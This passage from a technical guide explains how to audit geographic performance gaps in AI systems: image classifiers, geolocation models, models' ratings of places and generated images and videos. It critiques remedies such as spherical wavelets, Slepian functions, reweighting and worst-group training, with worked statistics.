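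A more recent study found a similar pattern. *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict how well an image model will perform on unfamiliar data, and used a 1,600-photograph version of Dollar Street. The models it ranked highest were more accurate for all income groups, but the improvement was largest for higher-income homes. Incomes in this version range from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it omits the poorest homes in the 2019 study. The paper covers image classifiers, so the size of the income gap in current chat models is unclear.

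Cultural objects can produce much larger differences. In *Polytropos* (2026), accuracy at identifying the culture behind a museum object was 80% for East Asia, 56% for the ancient Mediterranean, 55% for Europe and 25% for the Americas. The 95% interval for the 55-point gap between East Asia and the Americas is 43 to 67 points, so chance can't explain it. Part of the gap might exist because the American objects are harder to identify, for example if they come from more cultures that resemble each other.

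### When the objects themselves look different

Objects with the same name can look very different. All six systems in the 2019 study mistook soap in a Nepali home for food. Their guesses for soap in a British home included several bathroom fixtures. Some Dollar Street labels also describe an object's use, so a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show pots that keep things cool.

Gustafson and colleagues had annotators compare about 14,000 photographs with three typical ones of the same object and mark what set each one apart, choosing from 16 features. Annotators marked texture in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Roofs, ceilings and floors varied greatly with income, while pens and phones hardly varied. Accuracy fell three times as much for the quarter of object types that varied most as for the quarter that varied least.

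This supports the view that appearance causes much of the gap, but the test is partly circular. The "typical" photographs were the ones an older classifier had recognised most confidently, so the annotators were partly measuring how much a photograph differed from the kind that classifiers already handled well.

If people can recognise an object, a model's failure to recognise it counts as an error even when the object looks unfamiliar. Gustafson and colleagues collected 12,507 further opinions on the 2,476 photographs whose labels an annotator had rejected, about 18% of the total. People from the same region as the photograph rejected its label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere 46.8%. Local knowledge therefore made little difference, but rejection rates near one half suggest many of these labels are wrong or unclear. If such labels are more common in photographs from poor homes,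 they account for some of the measured gap. An auditor can check this by scoring the models again without the disputed photographs.

The mix of objects can also create a false gap. Suppose a model recognises 90% of pens and 50% of roofs, in rich and poor homes alike. If pens make up 80% of the photographs from rich homes and 20% of those from poor homes, with roofs making up the rest, the accuracies are

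- rich homes: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%
- poor homes: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

The model does equally well on each object in both kinds of home, so the 24-point gap comes from the different mix of objects in the photos. Matched photo sets such as *GeoDE* avoid this problem by including the same categories of object from each of several regions. If a set isn't matched, the auditor can score each object separately and average the scores using the same weights for every group. On *GeoDE*, the regional gap neither widened nor narrowed as models improved, so the widening on Dollar Street may partly reflect which homes and objects that collection contains.

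Objects in matched categories still look different from place to place, and they should, because a model for use in Nepal has to recognise Nepali soap. Changing the labels is another way to measure how much of the gap comes from naming. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) replaced the names of Dollar Street objects with descriptions of their function, and CLIP's success at matching labels to photographs then varied less with income. The auditor should also check that CLIP didn't do worse on photographs from rich homes, since vague descriptions could shrink the gap by making every group's results worse.

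### Locating photographs

Many vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can estimate where a photograph comes from. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, tested four of them on 1,200 Google Street View images from 111 cities. One part of the test used 60 of the world's largest cities, with ten images each and three answers per image. These are the percentages of answers that named the right city:

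| Cities | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the top 50 for millionaires | 72.8 | 62.5 | 48.8 |
| All others | 64.3 | 61.7 | 41.7 |
| More than 10 million people | 76.2 | 68.6 | 52.4 |
| Fewer people | 61.1 | 57.5 | 38.5 |
| Western Europe and culturally similar countries | 82.6 | 71.9 | 56.5 |
| Africa | 55.8 | 62.2 | 37.4 |

The second comparison is between cities with different total populations, although the paper's abstract describes it as between densely and sparsely populated areas. Even the "less populous" cities are among the largest in the world, so the test provides no evidence about rural areas.

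The number of cities also limits what the comparisons can show. In a smaller test of six cities, GPT-4o's accuracy on Street View images ranged from 37% in Shanghai to 90% in Sydney. If accuracy varies between cities with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between 20 rich cities and 40 others is

25 × √(1/20 + 1/40) ≈ 6.8 points

The average gap by wealth is 7.1 points, which could easily be chance. The gap by population is 13.9 points, about twice its standard error, which makes it more credible. All four models did worse in poorer cities, but this adds little evidence for a wealth gap because they were all tested on the same cities.

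The other part of the test used the ten largest cities in each of six countries. GPT-4o named the right country for 97% of American images and 81% of Nigerian ones, but the right city for only 57% and 22%. It answered "Lagos" for 44% of the Nigerian images, although only 10% were from there. Part of the gap in accuracy between cities therefore comes from the model's tendency to name the most famous one.

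All four models date from 2024, and newer ones do well on average. *GeoAgent* (2026) lets models move through street scenes before answering. Their accuracy was 52–81% for countries, with GPT-5 Mini the highest, and 14–50% for cities. These are averages over the whole test, so they don't show whether the regional gaps have closed.

Other recent benchmarks suggest that they haven't. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models consistently did better in North America, Western Europe and Australia. *TimeSpot* (2026) reported near-perfect accuracy for many models in Ireland, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and larger differences between models in Poland and Czechia. For some models, including o4-mini, accuracy was near-perfect in some countries and almost zero in others. An auditor would need the number of photographs per country to know how much of this variation was noise.

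*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the smallest distance errors in Europe for every model. More than 67% of its landmark photographs were from Europe, 1.1% were from Africa, and 1.0% were from Oceania, so the error estimate for Europe is much more precise than those for the other two.

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published gap, which is also the hardest to interpret. Models did 42.7% better on images from 122 YouTube items, mostly about Europe and America, than on images from 188 items on the Chinese video site Bilibili. In the videos, people work out a location step by step, and the makers on one site may have chosen harder scenes. Later work cites the figure as a gap between the best and worst regions, but showing that would require scenes of equal difficulty.

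### Changing one clue and keeping the scene

A photograph contains many clues to its location, such as buildings, plants, signs and people. To separate the effect of people from the other clues, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBiaset*, used an image editor to insert a person into 329 photographs with known locations, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. Each scene has 28 versions, which vary the person's apparent race, gender and clothing while the true location stays the same.

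GeoCLIP placed 81.9% of the original scenes within 2,500 km of the right position, but only 55.3% of the edited ones. For four small general-purpose models, the loss was 16–25% of the original accuracy. An inserted person also covers part of the scene, and the editor may change the background. Niccoli and colleagues measured these effects by masking the same area in the original and edited images. They also blurred the faces. This divides GeoCLIP's loss of 26.6 points as follows:

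| Cause | Points lost |
|---|---|
| The person hides part of the scene | 8.5 |
| The editor changes the background | 0.7 |
| Clothing, skin, posture and other clues outside the face | 9.0 |
| The face | 8.4 |

The errors often placed the scene in the region that the researchers associated with the inserted person's apparent race. When GeoCLIP or either of the other two dedicated location models had first placed a scene outside that region, the edit moved the answer into it more than 28% of the time. Some of these moves would happen with any edit, especially for large regions. A fairer baseline would be how often inserting someone of a different apparent race moves the answer into the same region.

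This experiment identifies a possible cause of gaps between places, though it doesn't measure such a gap. A model that relies on people's appearance will tend to guess the wrong location for photographs from cities with many migrants or tourists. The effect was stronger where the scene had no landmark.

### Recalling facts about countries

WorldBench, a 2024 benchmark by Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, tested how well language models recall facts about different countries. According to a summary by Wongso and colleagues, recall varied between countries. Models from that time are now old.

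An audit of this kind needs to measure relative error, because a mistake of 5,000 people is about 40% of Nauru's population but negligible for India. Official statistics can also be years out of date where censuses are rare, so the auditor should record the year of each reference figure. Otherwise, a model that gives a more recent estimate may appear wrong.

Wongso and colleagues tested newer models on a related task in their GeoDecisions benchmark. Six decision models estimated six quantities at 2,000 inhabited locations, and the team calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and measured values. When given only coordinates, the models achieved correlations of 0.69–0.88 for temperature, rainfall and infant mortality. For population density, built-up area and night lights, the correlations were at most 0.40 for five of the models and about 0.7 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When the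 models were given a place name instead of coordinates, the correlations for these three quantities rose to 0.69–0.87.

These results show that current models can rank places well worldwide, but not whether they do worse in some regions. Temperature mostly follows latitude, so a model could get a high global correlation while ranking places badly within Africa. Satellite poverty maps have a similar weakness within cities. An auditor should also calculate the correlation separately for each region.

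### Rating the people who live in a place

When a model rates residents on a quality such as intelligence, an unbiased one would give every place the same rating or random ones. To measure how far models depart from this, Manvi and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, used the bias score

B = ρ × MAD × α²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant mortality, which stands in for poverty. MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their mean. The answer rate, α, is the share of questions the model answered. A negative B means that poorer places got lower ratings. (Manvi and colleagues used infant survival, which reverses the sign.)

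Wongso and colleagues applied this score to the same 2,000 locations, with ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. All six decision models rated poorer places lower on all five topics, whether they received coordinates, place names or both with a list of nearby places. The scores with the full information were as follows, with two older models for comparison:

| Model | Intelligence | Attractiveness | Likability | Morality | Work ethic |
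|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gemini Pro (older) | −0.54 | −0.36 | −0.42 | −0.77 | −0.63 |
| KnowLine-31B | −0.84 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.79 |
| Sieve-31B | −0.68 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.47 |
| Jev-1.14 | −0.64 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| pplx-decider | −0.51 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| GLiDE-27B | −0.45 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
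| GPT-6 Luna | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.17 |

Newer models are not consistently less biased than older ones. Much of the bias was already present in the language models that developers adapted into decision models. Gemma 4, one of those language models, scored −0.73 for intelligence.

GPT-6 Luna's scores near zero need care. In a check with 500 place names, its intelligence ratings had a correlation of −0.62 with infant mortality, a mean absolute deviation of 0.10 and an answer rate of 0.88. For Jev-1.14, the figures were −0.90, 0.70 and 1.00:

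- GPT-6 Luna: −0.62 × 0.10 × 0.88² ≈ −0.05
- Jev-1.14: −0.90 × 0.70 × 1.00² ≈ −0.63

GPT-6 Luna gave nearly every place a rating of about 5.0, but the small differences between ratings tended to favour richer places. If a user only needs to sort places, those differences could matter as much as Jev-1.14's larger ones. Refusing half the questions also cuts a model's score to a quarter. An audit should report all three parts of the formula, with the answer rate for each region.

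Wongso and colleagues also tried four other wordings of the prompt. Jev-1.14's correlation for intelligence stayed between −0.72 and −0.90, but GPT-6 Luna's was less stable. It was −0.01 with place names and a reversed scale, and the model refused 61% of the questions with coordinates and the same scale. The results come from an artificial question, so they don't show how much the bias affects an ordinary task such as grading job applications.

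*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* is weaker evidence. It asked each model each forced-choice question only once, between July and September 2024, and its score doesn't reflect which of the two regions a model picked. A model that always chose the poorer region would get the same score as one that always chose the richer. Many prompts also required a one-word answer, so the score partly measures how well a model follows instructions. With 100 questions, a score of 2.5 out of 10 has a margin of error of about ±0.85, too wide to separate the four lowest-scoring models. An auditor could measure the direction of bias by asking each question with the regions in both orders and counting how often the model picks each region.

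### Generated pictures and videos

Image generators can have output bias too. *GeoDiv* (2026) compared four generators' pictures of different countries. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia got lower socio-economic ratings, while pictures of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan got the highest. The difference in average ratings isn't necessarily a distortion, since average incomes also differ. A clearer fault is that no generator produced a wide range of living conditions for any country. A user who asks for a house in Nigeria will rarely see an expensive one, although many exist.

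For a named landmark, an auditor can check accuracy instead. In January 2026, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, tested OpenAI's Sora 2 on 500 tourist attractions. They generated one four-second video of each and compared five frames with a real photograph. Human judges scored the likeness from 0 to 5:

| Region | Attractions | Average score | Standard deviation |
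|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 67 | 3.62 | 0.77 |
| Oceania | 5 | 3.60 | 0.42 |
| Europe | 249 | 3.02 | 0.86 |
| Africa | 8 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Asia | 52 | 2.93 | 0.91 |

These rows add up to 381 attractions, not 500. Liu and Zhang conclude that the model's visual knowledge is fairly uniform across regions because every difference they tested was below one point. But one point is more than the standard deviation within any region, so a gap could be large relative to that spread and still fall below one point. The Americas scored 0.69 points higher than Asia, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.99, and 0.60 points higher than Europe. Both differences exceed what chance explains, so they are geographic performance gaps in the usual sense. The difference between the Global North and South was much smaller, at 0.17 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

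The prompts may also have made the gaps look smaller. GPT-5.1 wrote a detailed description of each scene, including its architecture, so Sora 2 could use those details as well as what it had learned about the place. In a separate test of 50 attractions, replacing a one-sentence prompt with a detailed one raised an AI judge's average score from 3.49 to 3.78. An auditor who wants to measure only what the model has learned should use one-sentence prompts for every attraction.

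Africa's result is too imprecise to support a claim of equal performance. With eight attractions, the 95% interval around its average runs from about 2.4 to 3.6. Narrowing it to ±0.2 would take about 50 African attractions.

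## Reducing a gap and checking that it has not moved

A developer who finds a high error on islands can change the location encoding, the weight of each place in training, or the area that one model covers. Any of these can lower the error on islands but raise it elsewhere, so the auditor has to score every stratum again.

### Why spherical harmonics miss small islands

A spherical harmonic of degree L has at most L full waves around the globe. The Earth's circumference is about 40,000 km, so the distance from the crest of such a wave to the next trough is about 20,000/L km. A plain weighted sum of the patterns can't draw anything much finer. The degree needed to match the width of an island therefore rises quickly as islands get smaller:

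| Island, treated as a circle | Width | Degree needed | Numbers per place, (L + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest that FAIR-Earth counts as an island | 315 km | 64 | 4,225 |
| Viti Levu, Fiji | 115 km | 174 | about 31,000 |
| Nauru | 5 km | about 3,900 | about 15 million |

The audit by Cai and Balestriero used values of L only up to 25. At L = 64, a single linear layer would fit 4,225 weights to as few as 5,000 training points, so it could match nearly every point and still be wrong between them.

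Computer arithmetic also limits L, to about 40 with ordinary 32-bit numbers, according to Rao and colleagues. The standard formula multiplies a polynomial, which can be huge, by a scaling constant, which can be tiny. For one pattern of degree 29, the two values at the equator are about 5 × 10³⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻³⁹. Their product is only 0.7, but 32-bit numbers only go up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the calculation fails before the multiplication. This explains why Cai and Balestriero saw numerical errors at L = 30 with this formula. Rao and colleagues used a specialised library to reach L = 120 for their own encoding.

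Higher degrees don't remove the ripples around sharp edges (the Gibbs phenomenon). When a sum of waves approximates a sudden jump in one dimension, it overshoots by about 9% of the jump, however many waves it includes. Adding more waves only narrows the ripples and moves them closer to the edge. A coastline is a jump of this kind, from 0 to 1, and an island has one all the way around it.

### The network can sharpen the map

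The 20,000/L rule isn't a strict limit, because the neural network after the encoding can combine the patterns in nonlinear ways. For example, at L = 10, the finest detail in the encoding is about 2,000 km, which is longer than California. Yet Rao and colleagues report that a linear layer explained 24% of the variation in California house prices, a conventional network explained 48%, and a gated network, which learns which of its signals to pass on, explained 65%.

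Traces of the encoding can survive training. According to *X Marks the Spot*, the network in SatCLIP turns harmonics of L = 40 into smooth regions that follow geography instead of circles of latitude. However, *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* mapped how many independent ways SatCLIP's output varies around each place and found thin, regular bands, which it attributes to the harmonics.

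Cao and Mai (2026), in *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders*, measured how closely trained encoders preserve the geometry of their input. At each place, they moved the same distance in 32 directions and recorded how much the output changed. They fitted an ellipse to these changes, as mapmakers do to show how a projection stretches the globe. The ratio of the ellipse's axes is 1 if the output changes equally fast in all directions, and 2 if it changes twice as fast in one direction as in the perpendicular one. Across 13 trained models from five families, only GeoCLIP closely followed its input, with a correlation of 0.88 between the input and output ratios. An auditor therefore can't use a model's input encoding alone to work out what the trained model will miss.

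### Do spherical wavelets close the gap?

Cai and Balestriero proposed spherical wavelets as a remedy. A wavelet is a small wave that fades with distance from its centre. The encoding puts wavelets of several sizes at centres spread evenly over the globe, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. A developer can then correct the map near one island without having to cancel unwanted changes on every continent.

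The published search used at most 170 centres, or one per 3 million km², spaced roughly 1,700 km apart. Many islands are therefore far from any centre, and the network still has to represent them with wavelets that also cover other places.

The abstract of *GeoWavelets*, a paper on the same encoding, states that it "successfully mitigates biases in localized regions" and stays competitive globally. The detailed results are more mixed:

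| Measure | Spherical harmonics | Spherical wavelets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of land and island loss | −0.88 to −0.68 | 0.04 to 0.51 |
| Overall land-or-sea loss, 5,000 points | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Overall land-or-sea loss, 20,000 points | 0.097 | 0.096 |
| Worst country, land or sea | Spain, 0.795 | Guyana, 0.816 |
| Temperature error, land | 0.076 | 0.087 |
| Temperature error, sea | 0.028 | 0.043 |
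| Temperature error, islands | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| Temperature error, coasts | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| Worst country, temperature | Panama, 0.333 | Cambodia, 0.232 |

The best evidence for wavelets is the correlation between performance on land and on islands. With harmonics, settings that helped on land tended to hurt on islands, and wavelets removed that conflict. But the listed settings give only 36 wavelet models per training size, and with that many, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.33 one time in twenty. Only two of the four wavelet correlations (0.51 and 0.42) exceed that. The other two (0.31 and 0.04) are too weak to show that land and islands improve together.

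For the land-or-sea task, a chart suggests that wavelets do better on islands as the encoding grows. The paper's tables give island losses only for harmonics, so readers can't use them to check the size of the gap.

The other rows are weak evidence that wavelets are fairer. In classifying land or sea, the worst country's loss is about the same as before and still above 0.693, the loss from giving both classes a probability of one half. Temperature error is higher in all four groups, by 14% on land and 54% at sea, although it fell in the worst country.

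Wavelets also do worse toward the poles. Cai and Balestriero note that the wavelets' projection breaks down there, and the loss they report rises clearly with distance from the equator. They blame this for a weak result on the land-or-sea data of Rußwurm and colleagues, where each of the two encodings did better at two of the four training sizes and they never differed by more than 1%.

The tuned comparisons slightly favour wavelets because their developers gave them 120 tuning trials and every other encoding 30. The developers justify this by saying that wavelets have more settings to tune, but a user with a fixed number of trials may not get the same results.

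In an independent test by Rao and colleagues, wavelets explained 34% of the variation in California house prices, compared with 45% for harmonics at L = 10. However, the test used "butterfly" wavelets, which Cai and Balestriero had found inferior to the type they recommend, with a land-or-sea loss of 0.194 against 0.142. The test therefore provides little evidence about that type.

### Slepian functions put detail in a chosen region

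Slepian functions are combinations of spherical harmonics that concentrate on one region. To find them, a program searches all weighted sums of harmonics up to degree L for those with the largest share of their energy inside the region:

μ = (energy of the function inside the region) / (energy over the whole globe)

Energy here means the squared value of the function, added up over an area. A function with μ = 0.95 is almost flat outside the region. The number of well-concentrated functions is about

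N ≈ (region's share of the globe) × (L + 1)²

A circle with a radius of 560 km covers 0.19% of the globe. At L = 120, where the finest detail is about 170 km, covering it takes about 28 functions, compared with 14,641 harmonics for the whole globe at the same level of detail.

The same formula shows why the method works poorly for very small regions. At L = 256, Sri Lanka gets about nine functions, and Viti Levu would get only one or two. A larger circle around Viti Levu would have more, but the finest detail would still be about 80 km.

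Rao and colleagues join these functions to ordinary harmonics of L = 10, so that the model also has a coarse picture of the rest of the world. For a land-or-sea test, they chose a region that follows the world's coasts and scored the models by F1 (1 is perfect):

| Encoding | Coasts | Islands | Uniform sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonics, L = 10 | 0.718 | 0.692 | 0.976 |
| Harmonics, L = 30 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.966 |
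| Hybrid, regional L = 10 | 0.725 | 0.693 | 0.975 |
| Hybrid, regional L = 30 | 0.749 | 0.722 | 0.977 |

On islands, raising L from 10 to 30 made harmonics worse and the hybrid better. A sensible developer using harmonics would have kept L = 10, and the hybrid's gain over that is 0.030, compared with 0.076 over harmonics at L = 30. Scores on the uniform sample hardly change, so an average score would not have shown the improvement. The table gives no spread between runs, and Rao and colleagues call the gains consistent but marginal.

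They also warn of information leakage. The region came from a coarse map of the world's coasts, so the encoding contained hints about where the test coasts and islands were. This matters less for a developer who only wants a sharper version of a known coastline than for one working with quantities such as rainfall or poverty, where nobody knows in advance which places need extra detail. A stricter test would leave half of the archipelagos out of the region and score the two halves separately.

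Rao and colleagues describe the FAIR-Earth package as unreleased, but Cai and Balestriero call it open source and give a GitHub address for it, so an auditor should check that the repository contains the data and code before planning to use the package. The island scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable because the papers use different coastlines and error measures.

### Extra detail for places that already have the most data

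Rao and colleagues also applied the hybrid to species maps, adding detail in one circle over the United States and another over Europe, which together cover about 8% of the globe. They chose these places because iNaturalist has so many records there, and they note that the method needs dense training data wherever it adds detail.

They scored the maps by mean average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every place where a species lives above every place where it doesn't. One test covered 535 bird species, mostly North American, and the other 2,418 species from around the world:

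| Encoding | Birds, linear | World, linear | Birds, deep network | World, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonics, L = 10 | 0.637 | 0.342 | 0.736 | 0.696 |
| Regional functions only, L = 20 | 0.269 | 0.011 | 0.711 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid, regional L = 20 | 0.704 | 0.460 | 0.711 | 0.701 |

With a linear model, the hybrid did better on both tests, even though many species in the second test live outside the circles, for example in eastern Africa. With a deep network, the worldwide score hardly changed and the score for mostly North American birds fell.

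These scores are averages over species, so they don't show whether the difference in accuracy between the United States and Africa grew or shrank. An auditor would need separate scores for places inside and outside the circles. A remedy that works only where records are plentiful can't be the main answer to coverage bias.

*Tessellating The Earth* removes the need to choose a region. Its encoding has 4,096 movable points, each with its own list of numbers, and a place gets a blend of the lists from the points around it. The points start evenly spread over land, excluding Antarctica, and move toward coasts and ecological boundaries during training. When the developers fixed the points in place, average accuracy on three classification tasks fell by 12.9 percentage points.

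This design is promising for coasts, but the main results are averages over tasks, with no scores for islands or individual countries. At the start, there is one point for about every 33,000 km² of land, three times the area of Viti Levu. Whether points then move to small islands probably depends on how many training images come from those islands.

### Giving neglected places more weight

Reweighting leaves the encoding alone and makes mistakes in some places count for more during training:

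weighted loss = Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose 32 of 5,000 training points are on islands, as in a typical FAIR-Earth sample, and each island point gets a weight of 50. Islands then make up 24% of the total weight instead of 0.6%. But the training set still has only 32 island points, and by Kish's formula, the effective sample size for the whole globe falls from 5,000 to about 510.

Cai and Balestriero dismiss reweighting because it needs extensive group labels and has an unknown effect on global performance. The first objection is weak for their own task because FAIR-Earth labels every cell with the size of its landmass. The second is a good reason to test reweighting, which they did not do.

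A simple calculation shows what could go wrong. Suppose the encoding is too coarse to separate an island from the water around it, and a tenth of the area is land. Without weights, the best the model can do is to give land a probability of 0.1 throughout the area. If every island point has a weight of 50, the best probability becomes

(50 × 0.1) / (50 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85

| | Island loss | Loss in nearby water | Average for the area |
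|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| With weights | 0.17 | 1.88 | 1.71 |

The island score is now excellent because the model predicts land in the surrounding sea. Reweighting can help if the model has underfit an island it has the capacity to represent, but it can't add detail beyond that capacity.

### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training chooses the weights automatically. Its aim is to minimise the highest loss in any group:

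minimise over all models: max(loss in group 1, loss in group 2, ...)

In a common version, the program starts with equal group weights. After every training step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales them to add up to 1. The published harmonic losses are 2.74 on islands, 0.21 on land and 0.11 at sea. With these losses and a large η of 1 to make the effect visible, one step raises the weight of islands from 33% to 87%.

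The method avoids choosing a weight of 50 by hand, but it helps only the groups that someone has defined, so it would miss a river basin that crosses a border. It can also focus mostly on a group that is simply hard to predict. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss would reduce this problem, but that minimum is rarely known.

The third weakness is that a flexible model can memorise 32 island points, which brings their training loss close to zero. The program then moves the weight to other groups, while the loss on other islands stays high. Using separate validation points to set the group weights helps if every group has enough of them.

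The main experiments in the 2025 and 2026 papers on wavelets, Slepian functions and movable points don't compare these encodings with reweighting or worst-group training, so it is unknown whether a new encoding beats a simpler change to how an old one is trained. The negative correlations between land and island loss suggest that a model using harmonics would lose some accuracy on land if islands were given more weight. A direct comparison would train each encoding with and without weights.

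### Separate models for separate regions

A local model devotes all its capacity to one region. Rao and colleagues provide evidence on this by testing regional functions with and without a global component:

| Task | Harmonics, L = 40 | Regional only, L = 120 | Hybrid, regional L = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, share of variation explained | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Japanese prefectures, accuracy near borders | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
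| Arctic sea surface height, share of variation explained | Training failed | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain in California and the Arctic came from the regional detail, while in Japan most of it came from adding global context. The hybrids also used 186 to 785 numbers per place instead of 1,681.

Local models depend on local data, so they suit California better than a country with few records. They also create a boundary, because places outside the local area get only weak regional features. When the team enlarged the circle in California until it covered all the test points, accuracy rose steadily for this reason. A remedy for one province could therefore fail to help the next one, so an auditor should measure accuracy in a band on each side of the boundary.

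If a region has little data but resembles better-covered places, a shared model with a regional addition is probably the safer choice. If it has plenty of data and differs from the rest of the world, a local model may be enough. If it has little data and few places resemble it, collecting new samples will probably help more than changing the model.

### A before-and-after check

The check compares the old and new models on the same places:

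1. Before training, fix the strata, the test points and the error measures. Also decide how much worse any group's error may become before users would object.
2. Give both models the same number of tuning trials, and choose their settings on separate validation data.
3. Train each model at least six times, using the same six random draws of training data for both.
4. Score every stratum, including those that the remedy didn't target. Add the area just outside the target, the poles, and any other quantity that the model predicts.
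5. For each draw and stratum, subtract the old error from the new one. Report the average change with an interval.
6. Map the changes at individual test points and scan the map for clusters where the error rose.

A simple permutation test needs at least six draws to reach significance at the 0.05 level. With five, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32 ≈ 0.06 even if the new model did better on every draw, compared with 2/64 ≈ 0.03 for six. These draws measure only variation in training, so estimating uncertainty about the test points still requires a block bootstrap.

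Here is an invented result for a land-or-sea model whose developer tried to improve islands:

| Group | Share of points | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 0.6% | 2.70 | 1.90 | −0.80 |
| Sea within 50 km of an island | 4.0% | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Other sea | 67.4% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Other land | 28.0% | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| All points | 100% | 0.145 | 0.147 | +0.002 |

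An auditor who scored only islands, other land and sea would see a large improvement on islands and a rise in loss from 0.10 to 0.12 at sea, which they might mistake for noise. The separate row for water near the islands shows that loss there almost doubled. Part of the problem has moved from the islands to the sea around them, where it could matter to a ship's navigator.

The auditor should also count the points on the wrong side of 50%, because losses can change with the model's confidence alone.

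If nothing has changed in 231 territories, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag about 12 of them by chance, about half of them as having got worse. Recording the largest rise in any territory each time the labels are swapped, as in the permutation test for gaps, corrects for this. A territory that isn't flagged could still have got worse if it has few test points, so its interval should also lie below the limit set in step 1.

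Where there is no test data, the auditor can still see whether the new model has become more or less detailed. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* maps the level of detail without labels, and its map of GeoCLIP peaks in the United States and western Europe, where many of the training photographs were taken. Cao and Mai's method, which also needs only the model's outputs, can show which places a model represents as similar. For each of 20 test sites, they compared the 40 nearest places on the ground with the 40 most similar in the model. The median overlap was 57.5–87.5%, depending on the model. Neither method can show whether the extra detail is correct.

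A smaller gap counts as an improvement only if the targeted group's own error fell, because the gap also shrinks when the model gets worse for better-served groups. If another group's error rose by more than the agreed limit, the developer can keep the old model for that group, try a weaker version of the remedy, or ask the people affected whether the trade-off is acceptable.

Developers often try several remedies and keep the one with the best island score. That score will be partly luck, because the best of ten equally good models will score above their average on any one test set. The auditor should set aside a separate set of test points, with enough in every stratum, and use it only once, after the developer has chosen the model.
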